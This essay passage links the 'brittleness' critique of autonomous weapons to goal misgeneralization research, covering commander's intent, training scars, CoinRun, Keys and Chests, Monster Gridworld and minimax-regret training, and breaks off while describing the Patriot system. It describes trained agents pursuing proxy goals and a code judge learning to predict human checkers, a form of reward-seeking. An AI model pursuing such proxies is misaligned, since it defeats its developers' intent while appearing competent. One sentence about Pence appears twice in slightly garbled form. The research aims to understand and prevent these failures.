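# Battlefield brittleness and goal misgeneralization in AI agents

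## Soldiers, machines and unfamiliar situations

An autonomous weapon, once switched on, selects and attacks targets without further action by a human operator. Limited versions are already common. By April 2015, according to Defense One's *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash*, at least 30 countries had defensive systems, such as the Aegis and Patriot missile defences, that could fire by themselves while a person supervised. More autonomy would be useful to militaries because machines react faster than people, and a weapon that needs no radio link keeps working when the enemy jams the radio. Critics object on legal and moral grounds. They also argue that war keeps producing situations nobody foresaw, and that machines are too brittle to adapt to them as soldiers do.

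AI alignment researchers, who study how to get AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend, also worry about unfamiliar situations. But many of them are concerned with a stranger failure, in which a system still acts competently in the new conditions but pursues the wrong goal. It isn't obvious whether the two groups are describing one problem or two, partly because "brittle" could describe either failure.

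Paul Scharre, then at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, set out the military version of the argument at length in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016). He observed that automated systems do exactly what people programmed them to do. An alarm clock set for p.m. instead of a.m. works as designed but doesn't wake its owner in the morning. Machines lack what Scharre calls the "common sense" that lets a person depart from instructions, so they may fail badly when events push them past the bounds of their programming. Under normal conditions, he expects machines often to do better than people.

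Scharre uses two cases to show what he thinks a machine would lack. On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, was on duty at an early-warning centre when the system reported incoming American missiles. He correctly judged that the alarm was false. Scharre writes that a machine in Petrov's place would have done whatever its programmers had told it to do. The second case is from the Kosovo air campaign. On 17 April 1999, the crew of an American F-15E launched a weapon at coordinates where headquarters believed there was a Serbian radar, and steered it by remote control using a camera in its nose. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture sharpened and the crew saw what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the weapons officer steered the weapon into an empty field. The tape later showed an Orthodox church and nothing that anyone could positively identify as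 a radar.

These stories show that human judgement can rescue a bad situation, but they are weak evidence of how often it does, because they are about people who got it right.

Scharre grants that engineers can build more sophisticated systems to handle more situations, but he thinks these systems are less predictable. He cites an industry average of 15 to 50 errors per thousand lines of code, which rigorous testing has in some cases cut to between 0.1 and 0.5. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines, so even the lowest of those rates would leave about 2,000 errors. Software also interacts with the world in too many ways for anyone to check. When eight F-22 fighters first deployed to the Pacific, all their onboard computers shut down as they crossed the international date line. The date line was well known, but testing had not revealed how it would affect the software.

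Scharre made one exception, in a 2016 footnote. An artificial general intelligence might weigh the wider context and adapt as people do, he wrote, though it would bring other, potentially more serious problems. He mentioned such machines only in passing, as a hypothetical, but they are the alignment researchers' main subject.

### The purpose inside an order

Armies give what Scharre calls common sense a fairly definite form by writing orders so that subordinates can tell when to stop following them to the letter. *Warfighting*, the U.S. Marine Corps' basic statement of doctrine, divides every mission into a task and the reason for it, called the intent. The Marines rank the intent above the task because a change in the situation can make the task obsolete, while the intent usually still applies. A mission can often be stated in one sentence that joins the two with "in order to", as in the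 manual's example, "Control the bridge in order to prevent the enemy from escaping across the river."

Commander's intent is the part of an order that states its purpose, so that subordinates can depart from the plan when conditions change. Under the U.S. Army's 2019 manual on command, *ADP 6-0*, subordinates are "required, not just permitted" to act on their own initiative within the intent when orders no longer fit the situation. They report the new situation and recommend a course of action if there is time, and act on their own if there isn't or if they cannot reach their commander. In either case, they must consider whether the departure serves the higher commander's purpose and whether it is worth the risk of disrupting coordination with other units.

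Suppose a lieutenant receives the bridge order and takes the bridge at dawn. At noon a scout reports that the river has dropped so far in the dry summer that trucks can drive through it at a ford two kilometres upstream, and that an enemy column has turned that way. The platoon is still accomplishing its task, since it controls the bridge and nobody is contesting it, but it is about to fail completely at the purpose of the order. The lieutenant tries the radio and gets no answer. Nothing in the order suggests that another unit depends on the platoon staying at the bridge, so the lieutenant leaves a few soldiers there in case the column doubles back, takes the rest to the ford, and sends a runner to report.

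The right response changes if the lieutenant is given the same task for a different purpose, to control the bridge in order to let friendly tanks cross tonight. When the scout brings the same report about the ford, the lieutenant should now stay put, watch the column go and tell headquarters. The two orders would produce the same behaviour on any day when the river was high. They require different actions only when the water drops, and a lieutenant who was never told the purpose then has no way of knowing what to do.

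One of the Army's favourite examples of soldiers adapting when a plan fails comes from Sicily. On the night of 9 July 1943, winds of up to 40 knots scattered 3,400 American paratroopers across the island, far from the zones where they were supposed to form a buffer ahead of a landing from the sea. Small groups still served the plan's purpose by attacking whatever enemy positions they found nearby, cutting communication lines and blocking roads. By the Army's account, the highest German estimates put their number at ten times the real figure.

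The stories in a manual are naturally chosen to support its doctrine, and officers have been frank that practice falls short. In the U.S. Army's *TRADOC CG emphasizes the importance of mission command*, General Townsend, then head of the Army's training command, conceded that many soldiers found mission command "confusing or insincere", because what superiors preached differed from what they did. Even when a purpose is written down, soldiers may misread it, and a superior may not forgive a subordinate who acts on it. Still, mission command does give soldiers the reason along with the task, so they can check one against the other.

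### What a machine gets instead

Suppose the army assigns the bridge to an armed drone. The drone has a camera and a target recogniser, which labels sensor data as target or non-target. Another component controls where the drone flies and when it fires. Engineers could write rules for both components or train them, and training differs enough from programming that Scharre's alarm clock is no longer a very good analogy.

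The recogniser is a neural network, a very long formula with millions of adjustable numbers, and it learns from examples. Engineers collect perhaps 50,000 photographs of vehicles, and people label each one "enemy truck" or "other". The engineers feed in a photograph and compare the output with the label. An algorithm then adjusts each number slightly to bring the output closer to the label, and the process repeats millions of times. Nobody defines an enemy truck for the network. It learns some combination of shapes, colours and textures that sorts the photographs correctly, which may look nothing like a human idea of a truck. Scharre describes an experiment by Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune on networks that could generally identify objects about as well as people can. When shown images that looked to a human like static or wavy lines, the same networks labelled them as animals and other objects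 with more than 99.6% confidence.

The part that flies and fires learns from reward, through reinforcement learning. The engineers build a simulator and run the drone through thousands of mock battles. After each battle, a scoring program awards one point if no enemy vehicle has reached the far bank and zero otherwise. An algorithm then adjusts the drone's control system to make the kinds of action that came before high scores more likely. The result is a policy, the learned rule by which an agent (here, the drone) turns what it observes into actions.

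The score measures exactly what the commander cares about, which is whether the enemy gets across the river. But the drone receives only ones and zeros, without an "in order to" that states the purpose of the mission. Its policy is whatever behavior those scores happened to reinforce.

What they reinforce depends on the battles. The training distribution is the range of situations on which developers train a system, along with how often each occurs. Suppose the engineers ran 7,000 battles in daylight, 3,000 at dusk and none in fog. They also made the river deep everywhere, so the enemy headed for the bridge in every battle. A distribution shift is a difference between the situations a system encounters in use and those it encountered in training. For this drone, a foggy morning would be a distribution shift, and so would a dry summer. Neither has to cause a failure, because the policy might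 carry over, much as someone who learned to drive in one town can usually drive in the next.

In all 10,000 battles, though, keeping vehicles off the bridge also kept them off the far bank. A policy that perfectly guards the bridge and one that perfectly guards the river would both score 10,000 points, so the scores give no reason to prefer either. Adding a few fords would have helped little. If the engineers had put a ford in 100 of the battles and the enemy had used it every time, the policy that guards only the bridge would still have scored 9,900 points, or 99% of the total. Keeping the bridge clear is a proxy, meaning something that matches the intended goal in training or design conditions but may not match it elsewhere.

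Brittleness here means a sharp loss of correct behaviour, whatever the cause, when conditions move outside those that a system's makers designed or trained it for. This definition covers trained machines as well as programmed ones, and is wider than Scharre's usage. He mostly has in mind a system that cannot step outside its instructions, but the trained drone has no instructions in that sense, only behaviour learned from what scored well in training.

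### What people carry over from training

People also train on substitutes for combat, and they too may learn the wrong lesson. Police and military instructors use the term "training scar" for a habit unintentionally picked up in training that does harm under real pressure. Psychologists use a broader term, "negative transfer", for cases in which practice at one task makes a person worse at another. It is a standing worry about simulators.

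The best-known story of a training scar is false. In 1970 two gunmen killed four California Highway Patrol officers near Newhall. Instructors say that one of them, James Pence, died while putting empty cartridge cases in his pocket, because he had been trained to keep the firing range tidy. Baker (2023), writing for the ammunition retailer Lucky Gunner, cites photographs of the scene that show all six of Pence's cases on the ground beside his car. Baker thinks the rumour grew out of a change the patrol made afterwards, when it told officers to drop their cases at the range and pick them up later. Athlon Outdoors' *Brass in their Pockets* traces a wider version to the author Dave Grossman, who wrote of several dead officers with cases in their hands but gave no documentation. The article found no verifiable instance. An older anecdote, from the Border Patrol officer Bill Jordan, describes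 a man named McKone who discovered after a gunfight that he had pocketed every case without noticing. But McKone survived, his opponent was 200 yards away, and his habit came from loading his own ammunition as a hobby, not from a drill.

What did happen to Pence is less neat and, to my mind-free reading of the record, more typical of how training fails.

What happened to Pence is a messier but more typical example of how training fails. He had fired six shots and missed, and he was reloading loose rounds one at a time from a belt pouch when a gunman walked up beside him. Baker tried a similar reload and took 13 to 17 seconds. Police academies of the time did not teach emergency reloading, and trainees loaded from boxes or trays on a table. Pence's problem was more a missing skill than a harmful habit learned in training.

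A better example of a wrong lesson comes from the lasers that American soldiers shoot at each other in exercises. The equipment, called MILES, registers a hit when a beam reaches a sensor on the target. The U.S. Army's *Live Training Modernization to be discussed at AUSA* lists foliage and buildings among its limitations. Ray Chandler of Lockheed Martin, which was competing to replace the system, told reporters that a cardboard box stops the laser, according to NTSA's *Training and Simulation* (2023). Soldiers distinguish concealment, which hides them, from cover, which stops bullets. The blog *Idea 437* (2006) quotes a RAND report as warning that the laser vests "equate concealment and cover". In the terms of the bridge example, being out of sight is a proxy for being safe that works in exercises but can fail in combat. These accounts describe a flaw in the training, but none of them measures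 whether soldiers who trained with lasers go on to hide behind bushes in combat, which a claim of negative transfer would need to show.

There is firmer evidence that behaviour changes when conditions do. The Center for Army Lessons Learned observed that soldiers carried out their drills for sudden contact with the enemy quickly with blanks, but very hesitantly with live ammunition. Some of that hesitation may be ordinary caution about shooting a friend on a range. *Shoot or Don't Shoot?*, an experiment with German police cadets, also noted that live rounds made people more cautious and alert. It mainly compared traditional firearms training with training in where to look and what to attend to. On a static target exercise, only the traditional group improved. *Blended police firearms training improves performance in shoot/don't shoot scenarios* (Olma, Sutter and Sülzenbrück, 2024) repeated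 the comparison with 52 randomly assigned cadets. In moving video scenarios, the cadets with attention training became faster to respond and to score a first hit. People therefore get better at roughly what they practise, but these findings fall well short of showing that the wrong practice makes them worse.

### The idealised soldier

In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, the international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller argues that critics compare autonomous weapons with a soldier who doesn't exist, one who sees accurately, reasons well, isn't swayed by fear or anger, and reliably does what he has decided to do. He says decades of psychology show that biases, emotions and bodily limits distort human decisions, and that danger and uncertainty make the distortion worse. He concludes that it is only a matter of time before autonomous weapons comply with the laws of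 war better than people ever have.

The objection applies to anyone who simply compares Petrov with a malfunctioning missile battery. It is weaker against Scharre, who acknowledges that people make mistakes and commit atrocities, and who wants people and machines to work together. Scharre also made a point years earlier that bears on Heller's, which is that people err in different ways, whereas every copy of a weapon has the same flaw. If 1,000 soldiers each have an independent 1% chance of misjudging an unusual situation, ten will get it wrong on average, and the chance that all of them will is negligible. If 1,000 identical weapons have a 1% chance that their shared software contains a flaw which the situation triggers, the average is also ten, but there is a 99% chance of no errors and a 1% chance that all 1,000 weapons err at once. Heller could therefore be right about the average number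 of errors even if Scharre is right about the risk of catastrophe.

I would not lean too hard on the word "independently", though.

Soldiers share manuals, instructors and equipment, so a whole army that practised with the same lasers may have picked up the same mistaken idea about bushes. Most people also share the biases that Heller lists, which push them in the same direction. Differences between soldiers therefore protect against mass error less than the arithmetic suggests, though soldiers are still much less prone to it than machines running identical software.

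Heller's case also has a weakness. He argues that autonomous weapons do not really decide anything, because they execute targeting rules that humans have programmed into them. That may hold as an argument about who bears responsibility, even when nobody foresaw what the weapon would do, but it doesn't help much in predicting how a trained weapon will behave. The engineers chose the drone's training battles and how it was scored, but it learned the rule of guarding the bridge and ignoring the river in training, without anyone programming it.

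Suppose the enemy gets across. On a foggy morning, the recogniser's labels turn to nonsense, and the drone circles, fires at a barn and misses the column on the bridge below it. This is a capability failure, because the system no longer acts competently in the new conditions. In the dry summer, the drone flies well, tracks every vehicle near the bridge and would destroy any that drove onto it, but the column crosses at the ford upstream. Alignment researchers call this goal misgeneralization, because the drone's skill has carried over to the new conditions without the intended goal. A commander who learns only that the enemy escaped could call the drone brittle in both cases. To know what went wrong, the commander would have to ask whether the drone lost its competence in the new situation or kept it and pursued the wrong goal.

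## How a trained agent comes to pursue the wrong goal

The scores used to train the bridge drone were all correct, but they were consistent with more than one goal, so something else must have determined which goal the drone came to pursue.

### Why correct feedback leaves the goal open

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives an example small enough to check by hand. An assistant learns to book flights for a traveller called Alice from flights she chose in the past. It scores each flight using three weights, one for each unit of price, one for having a stop and one for flying at night. It learns by finding weights that give the flights Alice chose the highest scores. Alice hates stops, dislikes night flights and prefers to pay less, which corresponds to weights of −5 for a stop, −3 for a night flight and −1 for each unit of price.

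Alice once took a non-stop night flight costing 7. The alternatives were a night flight with a stop costing 4 and a daytime flight with a stop costing 8. Her own weights give the three flights −10, −12 and −13, so the one she took scores highest. It would also score highest if the assistant inferred weights of −5 for a stop, +2 for night and +1 for price, as if Alice enjoyed flying at night and paying more. The scores would then be 9, 1 and 3. The other booking in her record also fits both sets of weights. Each time, the only non-stop flight left at night, so the record doesn't show how she would choose between two non-stop flights. If she were offered a daytime one costing 4 and a night one costing 9, she would take the first (−4 against −12), but the assistant would book the second (11 against 4).

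A neural network has millions of weights instead of three, so far more settings fit the training data. The settings that training finds depend on chance, such as the network's random starting weights, and on inductive biases, the tendency of a given network and algorithm to reach some solutions more readily than others.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turn this into a formal result. They call training ambiguous between two goals if both goals have exactly the same best policies under all the training conditions. If the two goals diverge badly under other conditions, and the training method might produce any agent that is fully capable in training, then it might produce one that pursues the wrong goal under those other conditions, even if all the feedback was correct. One of their examples is a system that learns from correct labels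 to judge whether code works. It may instead learn to predict what a human checker would say, which is related to the reward-seeking that worries people who train language models. The two goals require different answers when code has bugs that no checker can spot.

The impossibility result is weaker than its name suggests, because it shows only that a wrong goal can emerge, not how often one will. Real training methods are biased towards some high-scoring agents over others, and it takes experiments to find out whether these biases favour the intended goal.

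### Running past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their best-known case uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else scores. A program generates the levels, so an agent cannot do well by memorising a few of them. The researchers altered the game so that the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, and trained an agent until it reached the coin reliably.

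When the coin was moved to random places, the agent still dodged the enemies and cleared the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level. In training, moving right had been a perfect proxy for reaching the coin. The agent had never met a distinguishing situation, meaning one in which pursuing the proxy and the intended goal lead to different behaviour.

The researchers next trained agents with the coin placed randomly in different fractions of the levels. Doing this in 2% of levels was enough to make the agents much better at going for the coin, and higher fractions helped more. This is encouraging, though the 2% figure is specific to this game.

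Langosco and colleagues worked out how often an agent that could not see the coin would still bump into it by chance. Their original agent missed the coin less often than such an agent would, which suggests that the coin slightly influenced its behavior. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different learning algorithm, their agent scored almost the same whether the coin was visible or invisible.

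The agent might have learned to move right, but it might equally have learned to head for the end wall. To find out, the researchers made the wall permeable, and the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. This kind of training also produces a critic, which estimates how much reward lies ahead and guides the learning of the actor, the part that chooses moves. The critic's estimates peaked when the character was just left of the wall, and whether a coin was in view made no discernible difference. So the actor had learned to run right, guided by a critic that gave its highest estimates near the wall, although the reward depended only on the coin. A description of the agent's goal therefore has to specify which part of the agent it refers to.

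### Telling a wrong goal from lost skill

Both groups define goal misgeneralization in a way that distinguishes the CoinRun agent from one that has simply stopped working. Langosco and colleagues require that the policy earn low reward in the new environment and that its behaviour there look more like an agent's than a device's.

In this scheme an agent is something that acts to achieve a goal, and a device is something that follows a fixed table of reactions, such as "at a wall, turn left", without any goal. Write τ for a trajectory, the record of what the system did in one run. To see how well the agent model explains the run, take every goal R on a list of candidates, work out how probable the run would be for something pursuing R, and average the results, weighting each goal by how plausible it seemed beforehand. Then do the same with every table of reactions d:

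p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) · η_agent(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) · η_device(d)

The η terms are the weights. The policy counts as goal-directed if the first number is larger than the second on average over the runs. The idea is that a system that heads for the same corner from a hundred different starting points is easier to explain with one goal than with a table of reactions.

The researchers tested the method on a 20-by-20 grid. The first two columns of numbers show the negative log probability of four kinds of run under each model, where lower means a better fit. The last column shows the resulting probability that the run came from an agent.

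| Kind of run | Agent model | Device model | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in its usual place, and the run reaches it | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal moved, and the run goes to the old place | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Start moved, and the run wanders at random | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goal moved, and the run reaches it | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The method correctly sorts runs that the researchers scripted to imitate each kind of behaviour, but we learn little from this check about how it would handle a real agent that is partly confused and partly pursuing a goal. The researchers acknowledge that sensible weights for the goals are hard to choose and that the calculations quickly become intractable in large environments. For CoinRun and their other games, they proposed a plausible goal and checked whether the behaviour fitted it.

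The definition also doesn't specify how low a reward must be to count as "low reward". Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, suggest a natural reference point called baseline value, which is the value people would have got had they deployed no agent. An agent can fall short of the best possible result and still be useful, but it does harm if it falls below this baseline.

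Shah and colleagues add the requirement that the system be capable of the intended goal in the new setting. They provisionally count a system as capable of a task if someone could quickly tune it to do the task well, compared with training it from scratch. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a system has the capabilities it needs for the intended goal, but behaves in a way that is consistent with some other goal and not the intended one. "Consistent" means only that an observer can view the behaviour as doing the other task well, so the system needs no internal representation of a goal and no desire to reach one.

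The extra requirement matters if, for example, the drone's targeting works on roads but fails over moving water, and only long retraining would fix it. In the dry summer, the drone still guards the bridge with evident purpose while the column fords the river. This meets Langosco's definition, since the drone is goal-directed and scores zero. Shah and colleagues would call it a capability failure, because the drone could not have stopped the column whatever its goal. Researchers still disagree about how clearly one can distinguish capability failures from goal misgeneralization in practice.

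Both definitions exclude specification failures, in which the written rule, label or reward was wrong. Langosco and colleagues point out that the two kinds of failure can be distinguished by applying the original scoring to what the agent does in the new conditions. The score is high after a specification failure, even though nobody wanted the behaviour, and low after goal misgeneralization. The CoinRun agent, for example, scores low under the reward it was trained on because it collects few coins.

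### Corners, colours and keys

Langosco and colleagues identify two conditions necessary for goal misgeneralization. First, training must be varied enough for the agent to learn skills that transfer to new situations, since otherwise it tends to memorise sequences of moves and fail when anything changes. Second, there must be a proxy that correlates with the intended goal during training but diverges from it later. Both conditions are easy to meet, because nearly every practical task calls for varied training and complex environments contain many proxies. Even when both hold, however, the agent may still learn the right goal.

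Whether more variety in training makes an agent safer depends on what varies. In CoinRun, the obstacles and layouts varied enormously, which made the agent skilful, but the coin's position never changed.

The same researchers trained a mouse to find cheese in a maze. The cheese was always in the top right corner during training, and the mouse later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. The researchers then let the cheese appear anywhere in a small region around the corner and gradually enlarged the region. Somewhat to their surprise, the mouse kept relying on location until the region was quite large, even though the corner had become an unreliable proxy for the cheese's position.

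In a second maze the reward was a yellow diagonal line in a random place, so no location could serve as a proxy. At test time the maze contained a yellow gem and a red line. The agent went for the gem 89% of the time, excluding runs in which the red line blocked the way to it (n = 102). Training had not distinguished between seeking lines and seeking yellow things, so whether the agent learned the wrong goal depends on which of the two the designers intended.

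Keys and Chests shows a different kind of proxy, in which the agent keeps pursuing a means to reward where it no longer helps. The agent scores when it opens a chest, and each chest uses up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key the agent collected let it open another chest. The test levels had twice as many keys as chests. The agent needed only half the keys there, but it went out of its way to collect all of them before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the run trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many it was carrying.

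### When the agent changes its own conditions

In all these cases the researchers changed the environment, but Shah and colleagues describe a game, Monster Gridworld, in which the agent changes it. The game is played on a 14-by-14 grid with apples, shields and monsters. The agent earns a point for each apple and loses a point for running into a monster, unless it is carrying a shield, in which case the shield and the monster both disappear. The best strategy is to focus on shields while monsters remain and on apples once the monsters are gone.

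One agent trained on episodes of 25 steps and then played for 200. There are almost always monsters left during the first 25 steps, so in training an agent that always prefers shields does about as well as one that prefers them only when it needs them. In the longer episodes, the agent often destroyed every monster and then kept collecting shields it no longer needed when it could have been collecting apples. It gathered more shields and fewer apples than an agent trained on 200-step episodes, though it still collected some apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes had seen boards without monsters during training, and it behaved almost exactly like the one trained on 200.

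In training, the short-episode agent had always earned a point for eating an apple and never for picking up a shield. Its training therefore contained the information that apples, not shields, counted, but that information made little difference to its score. The game was the same in training and testing. The agent reached an unfamiliar situation because it ran for longer and succeeded at the first part of its task.

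In a companion experiment, the agent kept learning throughout, with no break between training and use. It earned points by chopping down trees, which grew back more slowly the fewer there were. At first it was so clumsy that getting better at chopping was always the right thing to learn. Once it became skilled, it cut down nearly all the trees and then earned almost nothing for a long time, until it learned to leave some standing. In versions where trees could not grow back after the last one was cut down, the agent never recovered.

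### Following a bad guide

A fair objection is that researchers built most of these games to produce the failure. Shah and colleagues acknowledge this about many of their own examples and say these reveal little about how common the problem is in practice. But one of their cases came from an agent that another project had trained for its own purposes.

In one experiment, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in a three-dimensional world. The correct order changed each time and the agent didn't know it at the start, but it gained reward for each correct visit and lost reward for each wrong one. In training, an expert bot often accompanied it and visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow the bot and remember the route. Shah and colleagues then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always chose a wrong sphere next. The agent followed it anyway and kept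 losing reward. It could have detected the mistake, because its inputs included the reward it had just received. A sensible agent would have followed until the first penalty and then started to explore.

The reward was correct throughout training, and the agent never received any just for following its partner. But it was also trained to predict where the partner was, which encouraged it to keep track of the partner and may have made following easier to learn.

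For comparison, the researchers turned the same agent's view of the world upside down. It got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. This is a capability failure, and the scores show why alignment researchers tend to worry more about goal misgeneralization. Doing nothing or moving at random in this world usually earns 0 or 1. An agent that follows the anti-expert scores far below zero, and well below what Marklund and colleagues would call the baseline, because it is skilled enough to visit many wrong spheres. The comparison doesn't carry over neatly to weapons, because a drone that has lost its bearings can still fire at a barn that may have people in it.

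### Which goal the learner prefers

Langosco and colleagues expected that when training leaves the choice of goal to the learner's biases, agents would favour proxies that are easier to learn than the real goal, because the proxies depend on simpler features or are achieved more often. For example, "go right" is a simpler goal than "go to the coin", and keys turn up more often than opened chests.

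*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) gives this intuition a theoretical basis and demonstrates it in an experiment. The theory predicts that training should move in jumps from simple policies that do badly to complex ones that do well. In the experiment, an agent was trained to find cheese in a maze. The cheese was in the top left corner in about a third of the episodes and anywhere in the maze in the rest. The agent first moved up and left with equal probability. It then went reliably to the top left region, collecting the cheese on the way if it could. Finally, it headed directly for the cheese.

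The agent went through a stage of seeking the corner even though this failed in most of the episodes, and those episodes eventually trained it to stop. In Langosco's first maze, the cheese was always in the corner, so going there already worked perfectly and no episodes corrected it.

Simplicity is harder to apply to the choice between a yellow gem and a red line. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied choices of this kind on a much larger scale. They trained 12 agents to find one object each in a maze, one for each combination of three colours and four shapes. They then trained copies of each agent on a second object, which gave 96 more agents and 108 in all. Finally, they ran each agent 100 times in mazes with each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects, including some with colours and shapes that no agent had trained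 on.

An agent could have behaved erratically in such a maze, since its training gave it no reason to choose consistently between two unfamiliar objects. To test this, Brown and Young used the Elo system, which rates chess players from their results. For each agent, they rated every object using three quarters of the pairs, then used the ratings to predict which object the agent would choose more often in each of the remaining pairs. Excluding near-ties, the predictions were right 89.73% of the time across 298 agents, including some that had trained with a second, worthless object in the maze. This shows that the agents had fairly coherent preferences, but not that those preferences could have been predicted from their training, because the ratings came from the same agent's other choices.

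Brown and Young also attempted that harder task. Their model gives each colour and shape a value and simulates how training changes it. In a simplified version, where all features are equally easy to learn, training on an object raises the values of its colour and shape by equal amounts until they add up to a fixed target, say 10. An agent trained on red diamonds ends up with 5 for red and 5 for diamond. If it is then trained on red crosses, the colour already provides 5 of the target 10, so red and cross each gain half of the missing 5. The agent finishes with 7.5 for red, 2.5 for cross and still 5 for diamond. It would therefore choose a blue diamond over a blue cross, even though its most recent training was entirely on red crosses.

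The real agents behaved much like this. Values learned in the first stage persisted through the second. When the two stages shared a feature, agents came to value it more, and they learned to value the new feature paired with it less than they otherwise would have. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a cross still sought out blue things and diamonds. The full model has 57 adjustable parameters and makes its predictions from the training history alone. It predicted the more common outcome in 87.71% of cases, or 79.03% excluding runs in which the agent reached neither object. A version that used only the last stage of training scored 71.69% on the second measure. These percentages come from the data that Brown and Young used to fit the model, though its fit was nearly as good on held-out training histories.

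Developers cannot infer an agent's goal from its latest training task. Retraining an agent to remove an unwanted goal may leave much of that goal in place. But the evidence comes from one type of network, one learning algorithm and small mazes, with only one agent trained for each training history.

On average, shape guided Brown and Young's agents more than colour did, but Langosco's earlier agent preferred colour. Brown and Young attribute their result to a known bias of convolutional networks, yet both studies used that type of network. Part of the explanation may be that the average combines agents with different preferences. In Brown and Young's mazes, an agent trained on a red cross mostly pursued crosses, whereas one trained on a red diamond mostly pursued red things. The biases seem real and partly predictable, but they depend on details that an engineer would have to measure case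 by case.

### Training on the situations that separate the goals

The proxy persists because training rarely or never includes situations where it and the intended goal require different behavior. The obvious remedy is to include more of them. In CoinRun, Shah and colleagues found that placing coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level during training was enough for the agent to find coins throughout the level. The remedy also worked in Monster Gridworld, using longer episodes.

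The first difficulty is knowing what to vary. Many things never change in any given training environment, and the designers notice only some of them. Shah and colleagues imagine a scheduling assistant trained before the COVID-19 pandemic that learns to book restaurants for Alice instead of arranging meetings where she would like them. To prevent this, its designers would have had to think of including a pandemic in its training.

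The second difficulty is that distinguishing situations may be too rare in training. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* that ordinary training cannot be relied on in this case. If scores run from 0 to 1 and a fraction α of training situations are distinguishing, a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly loses at most α on average. Real training never reaches the exact optimum but stops within a margin ε of it. If α is no larger than ε, the proxy policy falls inside that margin and training may settle on it. The drone that scored 9,900 out of 10,000 was in this position. In two of the paper's three test games, ordinary training went wrong until about 10% of the levels were distinguishing, while in the third, 1% was enough.

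Their remedy is to stop averaging. The regret of a policy π on a level θ (one maze, or one practice battle) is the gap between the best achievable score and the score the policy gets:

G(π, θ) = max_π′ V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ)

Here V is the expected score and π′ ranges over all policies. Minimax regret training aims to find the policy with the smallest worst-case regret across all mixes of levels. One can think of it as a contest in which an adversary picks levels to make the agent's regret as large as possible.

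In the earlier example, 100 of the 10,000 practice battles have a ford. The drone that guards only the bridge has a regret of 1 in those battles and 0 in the other 9,900. Its average regret is only 0.01, but an adversary would train it only on battles with fords until it learned to guard the river. Choosing the battles with the lowest scores would work less well, because it would also select battles in which no policy could stop the enemy. The drone scores 0 in those battles, but its regret is also 0, so the adversary would not choose them.

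Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within ε of the best possible on this measure is also within ε of the best score on any mix of levels it might meet in use, provided the adversary can choose those levels. A policy that scored much worse on the real goal because it pursued the proxy would not be within ε of the best on this measure.

The theorem assumes that someone can calculate the best achievable score, which is usually unknown. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes an early method that trains two agents on the same levels and estimates regret as the difference between their rewards. A third agent designs levels that one of the first two finds easy and the other finds hard. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used later methods that store the levels with the highest estimated regret and reuse them repeatedly. The more advanced of these methods also creates new levels by making small random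 changes to stored ones.

In the game with cheese in the corner, all the regret-based methods learned the right goal when 1% of levels were distinguishing, a tenth of what ordinary training needed. The strongest combination, which edited levels and had access to the true best score, learned the right goal in all three games at every nonzero fraction tested, down to one level in 100,000. The true best score usually isn't available, but the researchers could supply it because an algorithm can solve a small maze exactly.

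Without the true best achievable score, the results were mixed. The practical substitute is the best score the agent has ever reached on that level. In the paper's version of Keys and Chests, an agent rarely does well by luck when chests are scarce, so the substitute is too low and the agent's regret is underestimated on levels where it is large. The level-editing method then did worse than ordinary training. All the methods except the combination with the true best score also failed below some fraction of distinguishing levels, because an adversary that mostly replays levels it has already come across cannot give the agent much practice on levels it rarely sees.

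The approach also depends on the reward being correct in the unusual situations the adversary seeks out, which are the ones designers are least likely to have considered when they wrote the reward. If the scoring program mistakenly counts a truck stranded in the ford as having crossed, an adversary will repeatedly train the drone on that mistake.

If training includes no distinguishing situations, Shah and colleagues suggest keeping several policies that all fit the training data and asking a person to decide when the policies disagree. Such a system may ask for help too often to be useful, and a drone without a radio link can't ask at all. Minimax regret can sometimes work without distinguishing levels at the start. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that the level-editing method could still prevent the failure if its edits could create such levels. For the drone, that would require a simulator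 in which the depth of the river can change. If the engineers fixed the depth, the adversary could never find a ford.

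## How weapons choose targets by indirect signs

Even a weapon that was never trained can follow a proxy. No sensor can directly detect that someone is an enemy combatant, because that depends on whose side the person is on and what they are doing. A radar detects an echo, and the bridge drone's camera records coloured pixels. A heat-seeking missile detects a hot spot, which is usually an engine but may be a pilot's decoy flare. A person or a training process has to supply a rule for identifying targets from these measurements, and the weapon acts on that rule.

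### From echo to impact

The American Patriot system, which shoots down aircraft and missiles from the ground, is a good example because several inquiries have described how it came to hit the wrong targets. Its radar sends out pulses and times the echoes. A computer joins successive echoes into a track, an estimate of one object's position, speed and course. Software then compares the track with stored criteria and labels it, for instance as an aircraft or a ballistic missile. A separate identification friend or foe (IFF) device radios a coded question, and a friendly aircraft's transponder should send back a coded reply.

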